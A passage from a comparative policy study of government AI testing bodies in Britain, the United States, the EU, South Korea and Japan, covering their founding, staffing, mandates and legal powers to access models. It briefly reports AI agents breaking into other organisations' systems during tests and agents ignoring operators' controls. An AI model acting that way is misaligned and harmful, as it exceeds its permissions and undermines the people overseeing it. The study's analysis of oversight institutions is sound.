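In his first progress report, in September 2023, Hogarth wrote that the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced models) when he arrived in June. He measured the team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in the field, which rose from 50 in September to 150 by the end of October. These totals show how fast he was hiring but don't measure how well the team could test a model.

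Jade Leung came from OpenAI and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director. The senior administrators had very different backgrounds. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had worked on Brexit and the government's Covid strategy before running the domestic team in the Prime Minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, had also worked on Covid and on a scheme to house Ukrainian refugees (UK government's *Nate Burnikell*). Both men knew how to build a team quickly at the centre of government, which probably helped when the normal hiring rules got in the way.

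British law normally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule and can grant exceptions. In 2024 AISI told the commission that the people it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. According to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the commission let AISI hire a small number of specialists without open competition, provided that the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The commission monitored the results, raised the department's allowance and later offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

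Managers bent other rules too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised one research post outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, while its other recruits must meet the usual nationality requirements. Even so, AISI pays less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). By 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service's advert for a new director (*Director AISI*).

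The Tennessee Valley Authority also hired outside civil service rules, but Congress had written that freedom into its statute. AISI's exceptions depend on the commission's continuing consent, so a future commissioner who disliked them could make it much harder to replace staff who leave.

### Testing by agreement

In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The institute's founding paper could say only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute, since no law required companies to grant it.

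Companies still had reasons to agree. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires secret information that governments hold and companies generally do not. AISI's researchers also find faults that a company would rather fix before release. Cooperation may also have looked like an easy way to delay regulation.

AISI built its reputation among researchers partly by releasing Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models, in May 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a method for having the model attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. The software runs the test and records each step, so another team can repeat the test on a different model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, now use Inspect. This gives AISI a little of the conceptual power that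 Carpenter described at the FDA, because people who adopt the tool also adopt its way of setting up a test.

That reputation did not guarantee access to models. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that Anthropic and AISI were still working closely together and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked AI companies to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. A British statute would have given the companies a reason to object to the request, but it might not have prevented the interruption, since American companies would be reluctant to defy their own government.

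### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute in February 2025. He argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that "AI Security Institute" better matched what most people would expect such a body to do. The timing suggests he also had foreign policy in mind, since days earlier Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris.

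The original mandate listed four areas for early tests: misuse by criminals and hostile states, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. Kyle removed much of the second area. He told Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose remit includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also promised closer work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

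Kyle claimed that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that Hogarth also said the focus had been on security from the start. But in 2023 ministers had explicitly asked for tests of biased outputs, systemic discrimination and threats to democracy, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had named bias and misinformation among the risks to explore. Kyle and Hogarth may have been describing what the staff saw as their job rather than what ministers had formally told them to do. Researchers who joined from AI companies had mostly come to study weapons, hacking and loss of control, and Kyle brought their formal instructions closer to that work.

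Most of the work continued. Hogarth and Ilott kept their posts, and Kyle said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". AISI also continued some research on society. It later published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how chatbots change people's opinions, a subject the 2023 paper had listed under both misuse and effects on society. The renaming changed much less than a refounding would have, though it gave ministers a reason to refuse if staff later wanted to study discrimination.

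### A founder returns

The institute's leadership changed over the following 18 months. In August 2025 Ilott was promoted to run AI policy across the department, and Leung began splitting her time between AISI and Downing Street as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in Ilott's place (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the choice as a move towards security and defence and away from safety.

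In August 2026 the government made Henry de Zoete director and Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the institute's creation as Sunak's AI adviser. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of the campaign to leave the European Union. A Labour government had chosen a founder from the opposing party, which suggests that ministers of both parties saw the institute in similar terms. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September and became vice-chair. With so many of the founders still in charge, it is too early to tell whether their habits will outlast them.

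In July 2026, a month before de Zoete's appointment, Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026)). The move brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister, but Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

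AISI fits Moe's expectation that British politicians would put less effort into protecting agencies by law. A statute might not have stopped a determined government from changing the institute's name or department, so the better reason for Parliament to pass one is to give someone power over AI companies.

### The argument over powers in late 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a 2025 LabourList article, criticised the party for not having introduced a bill more than a year after winning the election.

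On 12 October 2026 the government announced measures against AI risks. It said it would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. Officials would also examine how to report near misses and respond to serious incidents involving AI agents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that a reporting duty might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that had been attacked, not to AI companies.

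The AI minister defended the plans in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws against child labour had achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors, and concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. The history also supports his critics, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories and AISI has no equivalent right to examine a model.

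The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sided with the critics. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it.

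The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the regulator could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. Pausing training would be the hardest of these powers to use, and far harder than keeping a model off the British market, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China.

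Burnham's response so far has relied on persuasion. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee about a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. AISI is to propose standards for the agreement. Burnham also asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

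### Should the testers also enforce?

The main argument for a separate regulator is that companies may show more to scientists who cannot punish them. A developer that notices its model deceiving people has good reason to ask AISI for help, but less reason if AISI could block the release. Scientists outside a regulator can also publish uncertain findings without preparing each one for a court challenge. If AISI had to approve models, its staff might come to fear a wrong approval more than anything else, as FDA reviewers tend to, which could affect how they interpret ambiguous results.

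However, a separate regulator would be hard to staff because few people can do the work. AISI needed special permission to hire its researchers quickly, and a second body would have to compete for the same candidates or depend on AISI's judgement. The LabourList article argued for making AISI the regulator because it already has the expertise. Separation can also leave good evidence unused, as when OSHA acted on few of the separate research institute's recommendations.

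Separating AISI from the regulator may not keep companies candid either, because if the regulator can act on AISI's evidence, developers will know that anything they show the scientists could stop a release. The events of September 2026 also weakened the case for relying on goodwill by showing that companies' willingness to cooperate depended partly on the White House. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to examine models and leave penalties to the new regulator. To avoid repeating OSHA's experience, it would also have to require the regulator to respond to AISI's findings, perhaps by publishing its reasons whenever it decided not to act.

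## The US centre for testing AI models

The United States announced a testing body in the same week that Britain created AISI. Like Britain, it did so without a statute. The body opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has much less money than AISI and has repeatedly lost directors, but it was still testing companies' newest models in the summer of 2026.

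### Founding inside NIST

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, to write guidelines for testing advanced models. It also required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the Commerce Department would set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST.

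Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, not the order itself, created the institute. She used powers her department already had, including those under a January 2021 law that required NIST to develop standards and measurements for AI. Congress provided the first $10 million in March 2024 but did not give the institute a statute of its own. A later Secretary could therefore rename it, reorganize it or replace its head without asking Congress.

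NIST cannot punish companies. It usually develops standards by bringing companies and researchers together until they broadly agree, and the institute began the same way, with a consortium of outside members. More than 280 organizations had joined by December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. If the chair of the Federal Trade Commission had founded the institute instead of Raimondo, its first staff would probably have included many more lawyers experienced in suing companies.

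### Kelly and her first hires

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser, had worked on Biden's order but was not an AI researcher, so the institute's technical direction depended heavily on the people under her. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on managing AI risks, became chief technology officer. In April Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. He had led a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models follow their users' intentions, then founded a non-profit whose staff tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release.

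Some NIST staff reportedly opposed Christiano's appointment. In March the news site VentureBeat had cited unnamed sources who said that some were threatening to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, could damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. They also complained that the department had rushed his hiring. No mass resignations became public, so the report may have exaggerated the opposition. But Christiano had spent years working on dangers that future models might pose, whereas NIST's scientists were used to measuring existing technologies, such as facial recognition.

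In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like AISI's. In November the two institutes published results from a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. The institutes examined whether each model could help with biological research, hacking and software development.

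### A new president and a new mission

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies no longer had to report on their largest models. The institute survived because its money came from Congress, its authority from older laws and its access to models from the companies' consent. But it no longer had a presidential instruction to do the work, and Kelly left in February.

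Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute on 3 June 2025. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign models, look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

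Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" because it shifted the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. The technology advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the new mission's attention to security weaknesses and asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. Both readings have some support. The new mission dropped some work the department had announced in 2023, such as standards for authenticating AI-generated content, but kept the tests for weapons and hacking, which were closest to what Christiano and his colleagues had come to do.

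The third name had less to do with the centre itself. In late September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which he considered a "fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order covers only communications and other "non-statutory documents", so a name that Congress had written into law would have been harder to change. The mission hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same sentence as an older description of CAISI, reproduced in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

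### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. The Associated Press also reports that he lost the job within days. The motive is less certain than the dismissal, because it comes from press accounts rather than a public explanation.

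Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, cites a named Commerce spokesperson as saying that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would serve as acting head. An unnamed official added that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. This may be true, but officials also had a reason to make a second quick departure look planned. They expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

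During Fall's short tenure, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. The decision should have suited the centre's expertise. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on what it could do. But Transformer says its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which it attributes to a contest among the president's advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, none of whom was legally required to consider the centre's findings.

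### The missing assessments

CAISI used to publish detailed assessments of some models, especially Chinese ones. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on 17 July NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI placed American and Chinese models on a single scale based on how well they solved a range of tasks. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent. CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 while it was acting for a user. The model seemed to resist this better than other Chinese models that anyone can download, but people who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

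According to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI in June from publishing assessments. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report in July, so the ban either began later than Transformer reported or had exceptions. In August members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, ABC News, 2026).

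In mid-October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents ignore their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But in late November the newest model assessment on the centre's page was still the one from July. The public record does not show why. Without published assessments, outsiders cannot check the centre's work, and it is harder for the centre to build the kind of reputation that protected the FDA.

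### What carried over

Christiano was still head of AI safety in the summer of 2026, by which time Kelly and Burns had both left and Fall was in charge. Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The Associated Press reports that some staff have left, so Christiano's staying is only modest evidence of continuity among the staff as a whole.

The methods are better evidence. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, the institute published research on agent hijacking, and it was still running such tests for the GLM-5.2 report 18 months later. NIST lists the old institute's guidelines and its joint test with AISI alongside CAISI's later evaluations of DeepSeek. NIST's November list of updates also includes another joint exercise, which the two institutes ran after the American one dropped "safety" from its name. The task itself could explain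 some of this continuity, because any new team asked to test AI agents would probably check whether attackers could hijack them.

CAISI renegotiated its earlier testing agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements and gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing frontier models, so the agreements may have remained in force.

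It is hard to tell how much the centre's tests have achieved. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But companies choose what goes into such reports, and CAISI may have given them findings they did not publish.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story, which is based on unnamed White House and Commerce officials. One of them said that six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help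 manage the centre.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press, also anonymously, that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Two news organizations have described a similar arrangement, but neither has cited a public order or a named official confirming it. Legally, the centre was still part of the Commerce Department.

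Supporters of the move think it would give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. The export controls on Anthropic are good evidence for this view, since CAISI knew about the models but was far from the people deciding what to do with them.

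Critics fear that political appointees would change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. However, being inside NIST had given the centre only limited protection. The White House reportedly removed Burns while the centre was there, and its assessments stopped appearing before the planned move became public. The new arrangement's informality may be a bigger problem than its location. If Raman is nominally in charge but staff take instructions from the White House, Congress will find it harder to tell who decided to withhold a report.

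Trump has also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, head of a new Super Intelligence Force. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on AI risks and standards, and these could affect the centre's place in government again.

### The bills in Congress

In 2024, committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to give the centre a statute. Neither bill reached a floor vote before that Congress ended.

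The current proposal that has advanced furthest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and write most of its existing work into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Transformer attributes the lower figure partly to a House rule that limits how much introduced bills can authorize. The limit stood at $20 million.

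Neither figure would guarantee the centre any money. An authorization permits Congress to spend up to a given amount, but the centre can spend only what Congress separately appropriates. For 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million. The centre also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brought its budget for the year to about $15 million. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation, which explains why it puts AISI's funding at about eight times the American centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

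Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee independent auditors, and leading AI companies would have to hire one. The companies would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, so the centre would still lack a regulator's powers. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats objected to how far it went, and its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

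The narrower bill only orders a study of moving the centre. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The Ash Council made much the same argument in 1970 for moving pollution control out of departments with other missions.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate the centre from political influence. A statute would make the centre harder to close, but the CFPB shows that an agency can keep its statute and still do very little. Neither Transformer nor Roll Call mentions a fixed term for the director or protection from dismissal in either bill. Such protection would have mattered most to Burns, but it is unclear whether the Supreme Court would allow it after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

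The committee's bill had not become law by late November 2026. CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA* notes that Congress had begun its last session by then before Democrats take over in January. If both houses do not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

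## AI bodies in the EU, South Korea and Japan

In late 2026 Congress had still not voted on a bill to give CAISI a statute, and British ministers had not introduced one for AISI. The European Union and South Korea already had AI laws covering their new AI bodies, but only the European law let officials demand access to an advanced model. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 but left its institute inside an existing public agency.

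### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office before the EU had finished its AI law, the AI Act. Negotiators had agreed on the law's main terms in December 2023, and the Commission wanted staff to start preparing. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the office in the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, and made it subject to that department's annual plan.

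Article 2 of the decision required the office to carry out its tasks "for the purposes of implementing and enforcing the forthcoming Regulation". Its tasks under Article 3 were to develop ways of evaluating general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks), to watch for unforeseen risks and to investigate possible breaches of the rules. But Article 2 also required it to support the faster use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, so the same officials had to both promote and police the AI industry.

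The decision created no new posts for officials, so DG CONNECT had to draw them from its existing staff. The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The first appointments took effect on 16 June 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office*. Lucilla Sioli, an economist who had run DG CONNECT's work on AI and digital industry, became head. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff and recruited technical specialists on contracts.

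The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the Commission the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. National authorities oversee most other AI systems.

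Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are inadequate, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and it can request access to the source code or to the model through the provider's software interface. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers date from 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies do not need permission to release a model, so the Commission lacks the veto that Congress gave the FDA in 1938.

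The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". In one set of requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

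The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, partly because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests.

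The Commission also has to be able to test the models it can legally inspect. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was still building its own secure test environments and was discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has outside help from a panel of 60 experts and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whom Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names as lead scientific adviser. The Commission acquired its powers while it was still building its facilities, unlike AISI, which had skilled testers before anyone proposed giving it powers.

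### South Korea's institute

In May 2024 South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the government would open an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024). The government had relaxed hiring rules for public research institutes, and ETRI's president hoped to attract a prominent director. He hinted that it might be Ha Jung-woo, who ran an AI centre at the technology company Naver (Asia Business Daily, *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*).

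The job went instead to Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Kim's three-year term runs until 11 November 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*.

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 with eight people on loan from ETRI. It planned to have 18 by January and eventually about 30. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* quotes Kim promising "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He also said the institute would help Korean AI companies avoid obstacles when expanding abroad.

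The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that the institute existed before the law that provides for it. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

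Under Article 12, the science minister "may establish" the institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks, according to *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal. Its tasks are to analyse those risks, study policy, develop ways to assess safety, research safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries and support the safe operation of AI systems. The government may also fund it. On this reading, the law gives the institute a recognized purpose but does not oblige a minister to keep it open or pay for it.

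The ministry kept the enforcement powers. The amended act's contents list, from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), has separate articles on investigations and administrative fines. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that during the debate on the bill, one legislator objected to the ministry's power under Article 40 to investigate suspected violations. The ministry said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which would hardly worry a large AI company even if the institute could ask for a fine.

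*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American technology think tank ITIF, recommended amending Article 12 so that the institute could test AI systems already in use and publish its findings. ITIF preferred this to regulating models by the computing power used to train them, which it considered a poor guide to risk.

The institute may not have enough staff for that work. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) counted six people doing technical evaluations in September 2026, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The British figure somewhat overstates the gap, because it covers roughly AISI's entire staff and only a little over half of them are technical, but the Korean team is still far smaller.

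The science ministry prioritizes AI performance and infrastructure. For 2027 it plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on them and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The safety figure includes spending beyond the institute.

Kim's own emphasis may have changed. In an interview just before the institute's second anniversary, he stressed that the public needed somewhere to take new worries about AI (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). At the opening he had talked more about helping companies. Two interviews cannot show how the staff spend their time, but they suggest that a founder's idea of an institute's purpose can change while the founder is still there.

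### Japan's institute

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024, nine months before the Korean one. It was set up inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on digital skills and cybersecurity. In its notice *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave the institute's purpose as "to examine the evaluation methods for AI safety and other related matters". The institute was created administratively, not by statute, so the mandate described in the notice does not have the force of law.

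The first director, Akiko Murakami, was a researcher and software developer at IBM Japan before joining the insurer Sompo Japan. Profiles published by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) list her Sompo post as chief data officer as current, so she held both jobs at once. One deputy, Kenji Hiramoto, came from IPA and had advised the government on digital policy. Another, Hideyuki Teraoka, had started as a ministry official. None of the three came from a company developing the most advanced models, unlike the heads of AISI's technical teams.

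Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, including those responsible for defence, policing, health and farming. In a structure chart from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025), a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy, and the director chairs a committee that assesses projects. IPA supplies the secretariat, and four research bodies also participate. Involving so many ministries gives the institute contacts across the government, but probably makes it harder to take a position that one of them dislikes.

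Japan's 2025 AI law did not make the institute a regulator. The Cabinet Office's bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, has chapters on general principles, basic measures, a national AI plan and a new AI strategy headquarters, but none on the institute. The law requires the government to study harmful uses of AI and advise the businesses concerned, with no fines for those that ignore the advice.

The law has still affected the institute indirectly, through the national plan. The cabinet revised the plan in July 2026, seven months after adopting it, because of the growing threat of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* says the new version calls for significantly strengthening the institute. The government also hoped to get early access to new models by working with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to CoinGeek's *Japan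 bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*. It had no legal right to demand that access.

| | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that sets the mandate | Commission decision of 24 January 2024, Article 2: "implementing and enforcing the forthcoming Regulation" | AI Basic Act, Article 12: the minister "may establish" it (English summary) | Launch notice: "to examine the evaluation methods for AI safety and other related matters" |
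| Host body | DG CONNECT, a Commission department | ETRI, a state-funded laboratory | IPA, a public agency |
| Power to compel access | Yes, through the Commission, for general-purpose models | None; the ministry investigates violations | None |
| Power to impose penalties | Yes, through the Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None; the ministry can impose small fines | None |
| Budget | Digital Europe Programme | Optional government funding; the ministry plans under 30 billion won for all AI safety and trust work in 2027 | Runs through IPA; larger than the Korean institute's, according to Edaily |
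| Staff | More than 140 planned in 2024 | 8 at opening, about 30 planned; 6 technical evaluators in September 2026 | Secretariat within IPA, with 12 ministries and agencies taking part |
| First head | Lucilla Sioli, economist and Commission official | Kim Myung-joo, professor of information security | Akiko Murakami, former IBM researcher and insurance executive |
| Source of early staff | DG CONNECT, plus specialists on contracts | ETRI | Leaders from IPA, government and private companies |

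### What the laws have added

The European law has made the most difference to access. When OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered too little information, the Commission could send a formal request and threaten to fine them for misleading answers, whereas AISI and the Japanese institute can only ask again. But documents are easier to obtain than a thorough test, and the Commission has not yet shown that it can use its right to evaluate a model when the company objects.

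There is weaker evidence that the laws kept these bodies going. The Korean institute survived a change of president and governing party in 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect. AISI also survived a change of governing party, and Japan's institute has continued under three prime ministers, though all from the same party. The evidence from the EU is slightly better. Legislators delayed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems in 2026, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on schedule, and withdrawing them would have required another change in the law.

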